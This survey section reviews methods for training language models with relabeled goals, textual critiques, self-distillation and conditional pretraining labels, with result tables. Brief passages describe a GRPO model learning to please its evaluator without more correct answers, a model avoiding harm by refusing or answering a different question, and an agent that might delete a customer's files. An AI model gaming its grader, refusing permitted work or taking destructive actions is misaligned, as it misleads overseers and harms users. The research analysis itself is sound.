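An agent can also achieve things that nobody asked for on its way to a successful result. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, therefore relabel successful attempts as well as failures. Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, works as follows:

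1. The agent attempts 18 tasks from the training set.
2. A larger language model reads each complete attempt and lists every goal the agent achieved, using a description of the possible goals. If it finds none, the program discards the attempt.
3. For each goal, the program keeps the attempt up to the step that achieved it. The larger model marks every action in this part as relevant or irrelevant to the goal.
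4. The new demonstrations join a queue of 100, from which the oldest drop out. The agent trains on a sample from the queue together with ordinary expert demonstrations.

The training program masks the irrelevant actions in the loss. If I′ is the new instruction, aₜ the action at step t, and zₜ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 otherwise, the loss for a demonstration of T steps is

−(1/T) Σₜ zₜ · log p(aₜ | I′, everything before aₜ)

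The training program gives this loss a weight of 0.3 and the loss on expert demonstrations a weight of 0.7.

The program also favours demonstrations with harder goals and fewer irrelevant actions when it samples from the queue. A demonstration with n relevant actions out of T gets the weight (n/T)^0.8 · n. Six relevant actions out of eight give a weight of 4.8, while six out of 30 give 1.7. A simple task with two actions, both relevant, gets 2.0.

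The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent moves around rooms and does household tasks, such as cleaning a cloth and putting it away. The agent was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and the relabeling model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Li and colleagues also tested WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. The figures are averages of three training runs:

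| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.5% | 75.9% | 62.6 |
| The same with relabeling | 93.6% | 96.3% | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.1% | 69.3 |
| The same with relabeling | 92.9% | 95.3% | 70.3 |

The gains on ALFWorld are large compared with the variation between runs. Having a strong helper doesn't explain them on its own, because the 70-billion-parameter model completed only 34 percent of the tasks in familiar rooms and 21 percent in new ones when it did them itself. Training the agent on demonstrations written by this model gave about 80 percent in both. The larger model was much better at recognising what an agent had done than at doing the tasks. Training the agent on its own successes, without new goals, gave worse results than fine-tuning on the expert demonstrations alone.

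The gain was smaller on WebShop because an attempt there is short and can achieve only one goal, buying one product, while an attempt in ALFWorld can last 40 steps and achieve several goals along the way.

### Changing part of an instruction

Many instructions combine a task with several requirements, such as a word limit, a format and a tone. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) delete the requirements that an output failed to meet and keep the rest. If an output has the right format but is too long, the new instruction has no word limit.

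The method trains with reinforcement learning instead of the next-token loss. The output receives no reward under the original instruction and a reward of 1 under the shortened one, so the model can learn that the output failed because of the missing requirement. Like SteerLM 2.0, the method directly discourages a bad output for the request it failed to meet. Ding's DPO stage uses the same contrast, treating an attempt as preferred under the new goal and rejected under the old one.

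For each instruction, the model writes six outputs, and the program chooses two failures to relabel. Early in training it favours outputs about which the model was uncertain, and later it favours those that met most of the requirements. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the share of outputs that met every requirement was:

| Model | Before training | Reward for share of requirements met | Random failures relabeled | Chosen failures relabeled |
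|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.8% | 26.6% | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 26.2% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 29.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

Relabeling improved every model, and choosing the failures carefully added a further gain of about the same size. Across seven tests and three models, the full method scored higher than the other training methods in 20 of 21 comparisons.

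Some methods rewrite the actions as well as the instruction. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025), a language model identifies goals that it could reach using what an attempt revealed, and writes a better route to each one. The agent consults these routes in a memory, and its parameters don't change. When Ding adapted this method to produce training data, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.6 percent of the web tasks, compared with 26.5 percent when only the goals changed. Ding argues that rewriting the actions can amplify errors in reasoning.

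### When relabeling fails

Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on how far a trained agent's behaviour can be from an expert's. It grows when the relabeled attempts rarely visit situations that an expert would encounter, and when their actions differ from the expert's. The bound is too loose to predict actual performance, because it multiplies the second quantity by 2(T − 1), which is 78 for the 40 steps of ALFWorld. But it identifies two real problems, trivial goals and inefficient routes. The effects of both appear in the success rates for new rooms when Li and colleagues removed parts of their method:

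| Training | 800 demonstrations | 1,600 demonstrations | All, over 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Equal weights for all relabeled examples | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| No masking of irrelevant actions | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

Relabeled goals tend to be easy, because agents achieve easy goals by accident far more often than hard ones. In ALFWorld, putting one object somewhere was about twice as common among the relabeled goals as putting two objects there, although the two were about equally common in the expert data. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5 percent of the relabeled goals. With 800 expert demonstrations, the agent always succeeded at putting one object somewhere but completed the lamp task only 55 percent of the time.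 Weighting the examples reduces this bias but can't supply goals that the agent never reaches.

Deleting unmet requirements has the same problem in an extreme form. The formula that Zhang, Yao and colleagues use counts an output that meets none of the requirements as a complete success at the bare task that remains. Their selection rule makes such examples less likely, especially later in training. The formula also never deletes the task itself, so a badly inaccurate summary could still pass if accuracy isn't one of the listed requirements.

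An agent that wanders through six rooms before it finds a mug has reached the goal, but supervised training on every step will teach a model to wander too. Masking removes the pointless moves, which are common when the agent is weak. With 800 demonstrations, relabeling without masking was hardly better than no relabeling. Masking only partly solves the problem, since an action can be relevant and still slow. Li and colleagues give the example of buying several items one at a time instead of paying for them together. Hindsight experience replay is less prone to this problem because its agent learns the value of each action and is penalized for every extra step, so it can learn that a shorter route is better.

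Relabeling can produce wrong instructions. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled demonstrations by hand and found 20 errors. In one, the model wrote that the agent had put a cool tomato in the fridge, but the agent had only cooled the tomato there and not left it inside. Training on this example teaches the agent to stop too early.

Errors seem to do more harm in Ding's experiment than they did in HIGhER. When Ding accepted new goals without checking how confident the models were, the share of invalid goals rose from 2.9 to 15 percent and the success rate fell from 26.5 to 22.3 percent. But strict checking also discards valid goals, since human reviewers judged 39 percent of a sample of the rejected goals to be valid.

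A better agent fails less often and so provides less material for relabeling. Relabeling only failed attempts helped when Li and colleagues had few demonstrations, but it lowered the success rate from 78.4 to 70.2 percent when they used all of them. Ding also found smaller gains from repetition, with success rates of 26.5, 27.9 and 28.2 percent after successive rounds. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabeling to robot tasks that the current model can't solve, where failures are still plentiful. The robot trains on the tasks its failed attempts did accomplish, so that this progress can carry over to the original task.

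All these methods also treat any achieved goal as worth learning. Every goal on the list in ALFWorld is harmless, but outside such a simulation, an agent might accidentally delete a customer's files, and these methods would treat that as a correct demonstration of deleting them. Li and colleagues suggest scoring unintended goals for usefulness and filtering out malicious ones before training.

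## Can the label be a written critique instead of a fixed token?

A written critique can serve as the label, but it worked in only one of the two main attempts. In 2024, a model trained on free-form critiques from GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote summaries no better than before. In 2025, a model trained on critiques from GPT-5-nano did as well on mathematics as one trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-5-nano could see the correct answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

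### Ordinary words in place of reward tokens

Quark's reward tokens are new to the model, so it has to learn from examples what each one means, whereas a word such as "nontoxic" already has a meaning from pretraining. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues replaced the tokens with words and called the method ALT (alignment with textual feedback).

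ALT otherwise keeps Quark's training loop. In the toxicity experiment, the ALT researchers used the same model, prompts and scoring service as Lu and colleagues, but named the five groups "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic".

In the results below, the first column averages the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations.

| Model | Average highest toxicity | Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
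|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, original scores | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark, original scores | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| Quark, scored again | 0.148 | 0.018 | 12.47 |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.004 | 12.31 |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduces toxicity by 62 percent compared with PPO, from 0.218 to 0.082. But they copied the PPO figure from an earlier paper, and Google had changed the Perspective API since then. When they scored the same trained Quark model with the version available in late 2023, its average fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's reduction would be about 50 percent.

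The comparison with Quark is fairer, and ALT's average is 45 percent lower. Both methods sort outputs into five groups by the same kind of score, so ALT's labels contain no extra information about any output. The improvement must come from the associations the model had already learned for the words in the labels, or from other differences between the two training runs. On story prompts, ALT averaged 0.113 and Quark 0.193. But the paper lists 0.193 for Quark both before and after the new scoring, so this comparison may still mix two versions of the API.

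### Summaries and dialogue

For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers started with a GPT-J model that other developers had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts. The researchers scored the summaries with a reward model, ranked each post's summaries separately, and labelled them "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" or "Horrible". They then trained the model on two summaries from each group. They also ran Quark with this ranking and found that ranking within each post was crucial. A ranking across all posts would partly reward summaries of posts that are easy to summarize.

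GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from a public PPO model:

| Model | Win rate against PPO | Reward model score | Average length | Posts used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 2.89 | 31 | – |
| PPO | – | 3.38 | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 36% | 3.52 | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT with five fixed labels | 50% | 3.58 | 46 | 19,000 |
| ALT with free-form critiques | 33% | 2.82 | 33 | 12,000 |

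With fixed labels, ALT matched PPO even though its summaries were about a third shorter and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses. ALT also used only a sixth as many posts, but it sampled and scored nearly two million summaries over the ten rounds, so the number of posts is a poor measure of the work involved. The saving matters most when posts are scarce and scoring takes little effort. The method would be impractical at this scale if people had to judge each summary.

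In the dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo served as the evaluator and gave each response one of four labels: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". The model being trained was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. After 20 rounds, it produced 49 percent more responses in the best category and 50 percent fewer in the worst. ALT produced fewer harmful responses than a public model trained with DPO and was almost as helpful.

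GPT-3.5 Turbo produced both the training labels and the test results with the same prompt, so the model could have learned to write replies that this particular evaluator rates highly. One of the example verdicts in the prompt gave the best label to a reply that only asked the user for more detail. In an example printed in the paper, a user wanted to prank a sister by filling her shampoo bottle, and the trained ALT model expressed sympathy for the difficult situation and asked the user to say more about it. One answer proves little, but such a label would encourage this kind of behaviour.

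In their reimplementation of SteerLM, the researchers wrote the same verdicts as numbers, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". The resulting model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or answering a different question. This is further evidence that words can be easier to learn from than numbers with the same content, though the model's very large perplexity weakens the comparison.

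### Free-form critiques from GPT-3.5 Turbo

Fixed phrases are still a small set of grades. In a further experiment on summaries, Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write feedback in its own words. They asked it to analyse each summary for coherence, accuracy and coverage, then write a sentence of at most ten words, then give a score from 0 to 3. The sentence became the label, such as "Lacks detail on the specific odor issue, but clear and concise." They used the score to balance good and bad summaries in the training data and to choose favourable critiques for the next round of sampling.

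After six rounds, the summaries had changed but not improved. Their average score from the reward model fell from 2.89 to 2.82, and GPT-4 rated the new summaries above the old ones 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers suspect that the evaluator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was unreliable, because it sometimes gave contradictory critiques of the same summary. In their printed examples, it also gave a score of 0 with the critique "Lacks coverage and accuracy, but concise" and a score of 1 with a nearly identical critique. If it writes "Accurate, concise, and informative" about good and mediocre summaries almost equally often, that label can do little to improve the model's summaries.

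### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues had more success a year later with what they call a feedback-conditional policy. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B using critiques written by GPT-5-nano. Training has an offline stage and an online stage.

In the offline stage, the base model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem. The program drops problems whose answers are all right or all wrong. It takes one right and one wrong answer from each remaining problem, and GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer. The model then trains on each answer, with that answer's critique placed before the problem and enclosed in two special tokens.

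The online stage repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a favourable critique from a pool of critiques collected offline and puts it in front of a problem.
2. The model writes four answers to the problem.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer.
4. The model trains on each answer with its fresh critique in front, not with the favourable one from step 1.

The last step keeps the labels accurate. Suppose the program asks for an "accurate and complete" summary of the landlord post, and the model writes that the landlord has raised the rent. GPT-5-nano calls this summary "clear but inaccurate", so the model learns to write it after "clear but inaccurate". If the program had kept the requested critique, the model would have learned to write the same summary after "accurate and complete". Training on the relabeled example still doesn't directly discourage the model from writing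 such a summary after "accurate and complete", and this same limitation led to SteerLM 2.0.

A critique can rate several qualities of an answer at once, but it can't identify a specific mistake. GPT-5-nano's instructions limit its summary critique to adjectives and adverbs and forbid mentioning where an answer goes wrong. A typical critique describes an answer as correct, clear and logically sound, or describes its reasoning as incoherent.

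### Results against reinforcement learning

The main competitor was GRPO. For each problem, it subtracts the average score of a group of answers from the score of each one:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G

where rᵢ is the score of answer i and G is the number of answers. If four answers score 9, 8, 4 and 3, the average is 6 and the advantages are 3, 2, −2 and −3. Training makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the others less likely. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Luo and colleagues trained GRPO on scores from 0 to 10 that GPT-5-nano gave along with its critiques, so both methods used the same evaluator.

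They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems and, after separate training on questions from many subjects, on three tests of general reasoning. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered training | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered training, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
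| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline training alone helped little in mathematics and did worse than filtered training on both kinds of test. Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from the online rounds, which trained the model on its own latest answers with new critiques. Quark also depended heavily on sampling new outputs conditioned on the best label.

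The feedback-conditional policy's final average score is 0.3 points higher than GRPO's, which is too small a lead to show that it is the better method. Two of the five mathematics tests are years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and one more correct answer on either would raise the overall average by about 0.7 points. The feedback-conditional policy scored higher on AIME 2024, by 25.0 to 20.0 percent, but GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025, by 13.3 to 7.5 percent.

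The result also depends on the training settings. With the default settings from Luo and colleagues' other experiments, the average was 35.3 percent, about three points below GRPO. It reached 38.7 percent when they sampled answers to 2,048 problems at a time instead of 512 and made four updates to the model from each batch. Halving the training batch size gave 37.7 percent. The paper reports only one GRPO result from each starting point, so readers can't tell how much GRPO would have gained from similar adjustments.

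GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers steadily higher than those of the feedback-conditional policy, but they were not more often correct. Luo and colleagues infer that GRPO was learning to satisfy the evaluator's criteria without getting more answers right, and that their own method resists this. The first part is plausible, because the score covered clarity and rigour as well as the final answer. But the extra score didn't make GRPO less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that it did any harm. The experiment also doesn't show how the two methods would compare when a program rewards only correct final answers, as is common in mathematics.

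### Predicting the critique instead of the answer

Critique fine-tuning uses the same data the other way round. The model reads a problem and an answer and learns to write the critique. In the notation used for the loss, with x as the problem, y as the answer and c as the critique, the three methods train the model to predict different things:

| Method | Probability that training raises |
|---|---|
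| Ordinary fine-tuning | p(y given x) |
| Critique fine-tuning | p(c given x and y) |
| Feedback-conditional policy | p(y given x and c) |

Critique fine-tuning on GPT-5-nano's critiques lowered the mathematics average from 27.0 to 9.1 percent. Other researchers had reported good results with the method, but they used detailed critiques that work through a solution. Here the model learned to describe an existing answer in a few adjectives, which is poor preparation for solving problems. The feedback-conditional policy works better with vague critiques because it still learns to write whole solutions, and the critiques only need to distinguish better solutions from worse ones.

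In a 2026 experiment described below, models improved when they learned to predict critiques alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that predicting critiques is generally a bad idea.

### What the model learns from the wording

To find out how far the model follows the details of a critique, Luo and colleagues took several critiques from the training data and used each as the label on the 500 problems of MATH500, one of the five mathematics tests. Three of them describe a correct answer:

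| Critique in the prompt | Correct answers | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

The model responds to the critique's wording. It wrote code far more often when the critique mentioned code, and wrote longer responses when the critique mentioned verbosity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not had this training, barely changed its output when the prompt specified which critique to expect.

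But the qualities in a critique are not independent. GPT-5-nano could check the final answers, so it should rarely have described a wrong one as correct. A perfectly trained model would therefore be right nearly every time after any of the three critiques. Instead, accuracy fell by almost 15 points when the critique combined "correct" with a complaint about code. The model seems to respond partly to how favourable the critique is overall.

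The hope is that a model could combine what it learned from "correct but wordy" and "brief but wrong" to write something correct and brief. This test didn't include new combinations, because all its critiques came from the training data. If the model can't fully separate correctness from style in critiques it has seen, it may have more trouble with ones it hasn't.

Another problem arose in the online stage when favourable critiques praised conciseness. Answers became shorter from round to round, and training became unstable. The model writes a short answer after "correct and concise", GPT-5-nano again calls it concise, and training strengthens the connection between that word and short answers. Repeated rounds favour whatever earns the label, including traits nobody meant to maximise. After the researchers removed the critiques that mentioned length, answers grew longer over time, as they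 do with GRPO.

### Does the method avoid scores and filtering?

Luo and colleagues say that their method works without answer checkers, conversion to scores or data filtering. This is true of the loss, which contains only critiques and answers, but the experiments used all three elsewhere.

The offline stage required knowing which answers were right, both to drop problems with eight right or eight wrong answers and to choose one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano received the correct final answer with every problem, so its critiques include the result of a correctness check. The pool of favourable critiques consisted of those that came with high scores. The online stage was stable only after critiques about length were removed.

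Choosing one right and one wrong answer may matter more than it seems, because it reduces the effect of the evaluator's mistakes on the labels. Suppose one answer in eight is correct and the evaluator gives the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time. With randomly chosen answers, favourable critiques would accompany correct answers in 11.9 percent of the data and wrong answers in 4.4 percent, so only 73 percent of the answers that follow a favourable critique would be correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 95 percent would be correct.

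Some of these steps would be easy to avoid, for instance by having a person write the favourable critiques. But essays and conversations have no known correct answer to judge against, and critiques are most attractive for such tasks. The paper uses mathematics and other questions with reference answers because reinforcement learning is strong there, which makes for a demanding comparison, but it doesn't test tasks without reference answers.

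The experiments also don't isolate the effect of using words as labels. Luo and colleagues argue that a score discards information that a critique preserves, but they didn't train a model with GPT-5-nano's scores as labels. That would have shown whether a model learns anything from "correct and clear; succinct and logically sound" that it wouldn't learn from "9 out of 10". ALT's comparison with Quark is the closest to such a test, but ALT's words held the same information as Quark's tokens.

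### Why critiques worked for mathematics and failed for summaries

The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish a single cause, though some explanations have more support than others. The models were about the same size, but Qwen2.5-7B is several years newer than GPT-J and probably better at using text in its prompt. The tasks, the number of rounds and the selection of training examples also differed.

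The evaluator's reliability is the best-supported explanation for the mixed results. GPT-5-nano judged maths answers, which are either right or wrong, and was given the correct result. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to judge the accuracy and coverage of summaries without such help, and its judgements were contradictory. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues limited GPT-3.5 Turbo to four choices in the dialogue experiment, they found its verdicts more consistent, and the training worked. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues also identify feedback quality as the key factor across methods that learn from language. They warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

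Detail seems to matter less. In one test, GPT-5-nano wrote in the style of an ordinary user, with remarks such as "I'm satisfied with the final result" or an admission of confusion. Training on these remarks gave an average mathematics score of 32.8 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for critiques in the style of a professional reviewer and 27.0 percent for the untrained model. The remarks are vague, but GPT-5-nano wrote them in the same response in which it checked the answer, so their tone probably still reflected whether the answer was right. Real users often don't know whether an answer is right, so their comments might be much less useful.

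Too much detail could be a disadvantage. A comment about "the specific odor issue" fits a single Reddit post, so similar labels will rarely appear elsewhere, and the model can learn little from it about good summaries in general. Limiting GPT-5-nano to adjectives and adverbs prevented such comments. Its critiques reuse a small vocabulary, so words like "correct", "clear" and "incomplete" appear thousands of times in training. In this respect, the written critiques that worked resemble a flexible set of fixed labels.

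If this is right, the most informative feedback, such as "the second step divides by zero", works poorly as a label placed before the output. When the model is in use, nobody can write such a comment about an answer that doesn't exist yet, and asking for an answer without that mistake rules out only one of many possible errors.

### Training the model to do without the critique

Several methods published in 2026 show the model a detailed critique only during training, so the prompt contains no label when the model is used. The model makes predictions with the critique in its input, and the same model is trained to match them without the critique. Researchers call this self-distillation, because distillation means training one model on another's predictions, and here the model learns from its own.

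In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question, a larger model criticises the answer, and the first model tries again. The first model then trains to produce the second attempt from the question alone. The method still needs scores as well as critiques, because it weights each second attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If correct answers score 1, incorrect answers score 0, and one first attempt in four was correct, a correct second attempt has a weight of 0.75 and training makes it more likely, while an incorrect one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely.

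The researchers averaged the first attempts because critiques can make the second attempts too uniform. If every second attempt is correct, each one's score equals the group's average, so comparing them with each other would teach the model nothing, even though its first attempts still fail.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model using critiques written by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, it solved 80.2 percent at the first attempt, compared with 37.3 percent after GRPO. The gain on MATH500 was much smaller, 54.8 percent compared with 52.6 percent. Results were worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques helped. Some of that help came from the much larger Qwen3 model's knowledge, which GRPO training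 didn't use.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second attempt. The model writes an answer y and receives feedback f, such as an error message from a program. It then reads its own answer again with the feedback in the input and recalculates the probability of every possible token at each position. The loss is

Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

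where training changes only the first distribution and treats the second as fixed. In their example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this sentence in its input, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that extends the range to n, and training passes that change on to the model without the feedback. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the answer equally.

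The same sentence would have the opposite effect as a label in a feedback-conditional policy. There, the critique describes the output that follows it, so a model given "includes n by mistake" should make that mistake. In self-distillation, the prompt presents the feedback as a comment on an earlier failure and instructs the model to write a correct solution. Song and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that feedback-conditional policies use feedback as a goal in hindsight instead of a step in a conversation.

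On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8 percent with this method and 41.2 percent with GRPO. The advantage grew with model size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method did worse than GRPO, presumably because a model that small can't work out from the feedback which part of its answer was wrong.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats feedback as one of several kinds of extra information the teacher can be given, along with demonstrations and worked solutions. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a model on its first drafts and the revisions it writes after a critique, again so that it needs no critique when it is used.

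However, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) reports that learning from a teacher with feedback can deteriorate late in training. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), giving the feedback only to the teacher improved agents modestly, so the paper proposes also training the model to predict the feedback. Song and colleagues had earlier added a similar prediction task to reinforcement learning without self-distillation, which raised the success rate on the knights and knaves puzzles to 88.0 percent.

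## Should flawed pretraining text be labelled or removed?

Some pretraining text from websites, books and code repositories contains insults, private addresses or careless code. A developer can delete these parts or keep them with a label. In published experiments, models trained with labels wrote far less unwanted text than ordinary models and often kept more general ability than models trained on filtered text. But none of these experiments was a completely fair test of filtering.

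### A label for every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained models from scratch with the design of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. They set three separate targets:

- avoiding toxic text, which a classifier called Detoxify scored sentence by sentence
- avoiding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, which a program counted in each sentence
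- writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide, which another program checked line by line

The text for the first two targets was a sample of 1.95 million documents from the Pile, and the text for the third was 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

In what they call conditional training, a label goes before every sentence or line of code. Suppose somebody on the forum replied to the landlord post:

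> *(good)* The lease says two weeks, so the landlord is already late. *(bad)* Only an idiot would pay a deposit in cash. *(good)* Send a letter and keep a copy.

If s₁ to sₙ are the sentences of a document and c₁ to cₙ are their labels, the loss is

−log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

Korbak and colleagues labelled a sentence "good" only if it contained no personal data, and a line of Python "good" only if it broke no style rules. For toxicity, they labelled a sentence "good" only if its estimated probability of being toxic was at most 0.00056. They left 1 percent of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

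When the model writes prose, a program supplies "good" once at the start and then sets the probability of both labels to zero. For code, the program blocks only "bad", lets the model write "good" before each line, and removes the "good" labels afterwards.

Filtering judges whole documents. Let R(sᵢ) be the reward for a sentence, such as minus its probability of being toxic. The loss for a document x is then

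−log p(x) if [R(s₁) + … + R(sₙ)]/n > t, and 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold. The training program repeated the remaining documents until it had used the same number of tokens as the other methods.

Korbak and colleagues tried three other ways to use the scores. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(R/β), and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward from R. The two weighted methods improved the models' text only slightly. Reward-weighted regression probably helped so little because β was 1 in the toxicity experiment, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37 percent of its weight and the model still learned to write it.

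### Toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training gave the best results for toxicity and personal data, with filtering second on both. Filtering did best on Python style.

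General ability is harder to measure. Korbak and colleagues estimated each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, by averaging log(p_GPT-3/p) over samples from GPT-3, where p_GPT-3 and p are the probabilities that GPT-3 and the tested model give to each sample. A low value means the model predicts text much as GPT-3 does. For Python, they used Codex, a model trained on code, instead of GPT-3. By this measure, conditional training offered the best combination of low toxicity and general ability, while filtering reduced ability more than any other method on the personal data and Python style tasks.

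However, this measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and the results differed on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Filtering was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary training there when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two weighted methods.

For the other two targets, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models on eight language tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. The average scores were:

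| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Conditional training scored 0.4 and 1.1 points higher than filtering. These differences are small, because fine-tuning the same model again typically changed its average by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and pretraining the models again could have changed the scores further.

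Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against hostile prompts. Over ten rounds, the language model InstructGPT wrote prompts likely to provoke each kind of failure, building on the most successful prompts so far. On toxicity and personal data, the average score after conditional training was up to ten times lower than after ordinary training, but it was still rising in the last round.

The conditional model was less consistently protected against the most effective single prompts. The worst insult drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, while the worst prompt against the conditional model averaged 0.16. For personal data, the worst prompt against the conditional model was a list of email addresses, which the model presumably continued. It scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt against the ordinary model.

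### Sentences against whole documents

The comparison put filtering at a disadvantage because filtering removed whole documents, while conditional training labelled single sentences. If one insult in a 50-sentence forum thread has a toxicity score of 0.9 and every other sentence scores 0.0002, the average is 0.018, more than 20 times the filter's limit of 0.00078. The filter therefore discards all 50 sentences, while conditional training labels the insult "bad" and the other 49 sentences "good". The filter would also keep a document in which every sentence scores 0.0007, although conditional training would label every sentence "bad".

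Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling documents. Their experiment labelled sentences but filtered whole documents, which Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), calls "an unfortunate mismatch". The thesis explains that filtering smaller units would have required further changes to make the model generate complete documents.

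A fairer alternative would have been to leave bad sentences in the input but mask the loss on them. The model would then have each bad sentence as context when predicting the next one, but would not learn to write bad sentences. None of the five methods does this, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of labels from the benefit of judging each sentence on its own.

Training on repeated documents also put filtering at a disadvantage. The training text was only a sample of the Pile, so Korbak and colleagues could have replaced the discarded documents with new ones that passed the filter. But a developer who already uses all the available text can't do this, and Korbak and colleagues argue that a lack of good data already limits language models. Their setup is therefore unfair to filtering unless text is scarce.

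The comparison was otherwise careful, with a separate search for each method's best learning rate, batch size and threshold. Filtering did well despite its handicaps, which makes it more likely that a better filter would close some of the gap.

### Labels from the start or in fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels could be introduced as late as fine-tuning. They trained models normally for 50 or 90 percent of pretraining, then used conditional training for the remaining tokens. The model with labels from the start wrote 1.3 items of personal data per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when labels began halfway through and 2.3 when they covered only the last tenth. That model was also more robust to hostile prompts. After ten rounds of attack, its score for personal data was about the same as a fine-tuned model's after one round.

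Starting early also means training on more labelled text, so these results don't show that labels matter more at the start than at the end. The shortest run was also disrupted because adding the two label tokens to an existing model made it temporarily worse. The effect was noticeable for about 100 million tokens, a third of that run.

Labelling all the pretraining text may not be necessary. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2, a 2023 model, after labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

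### A warning tag inside the text

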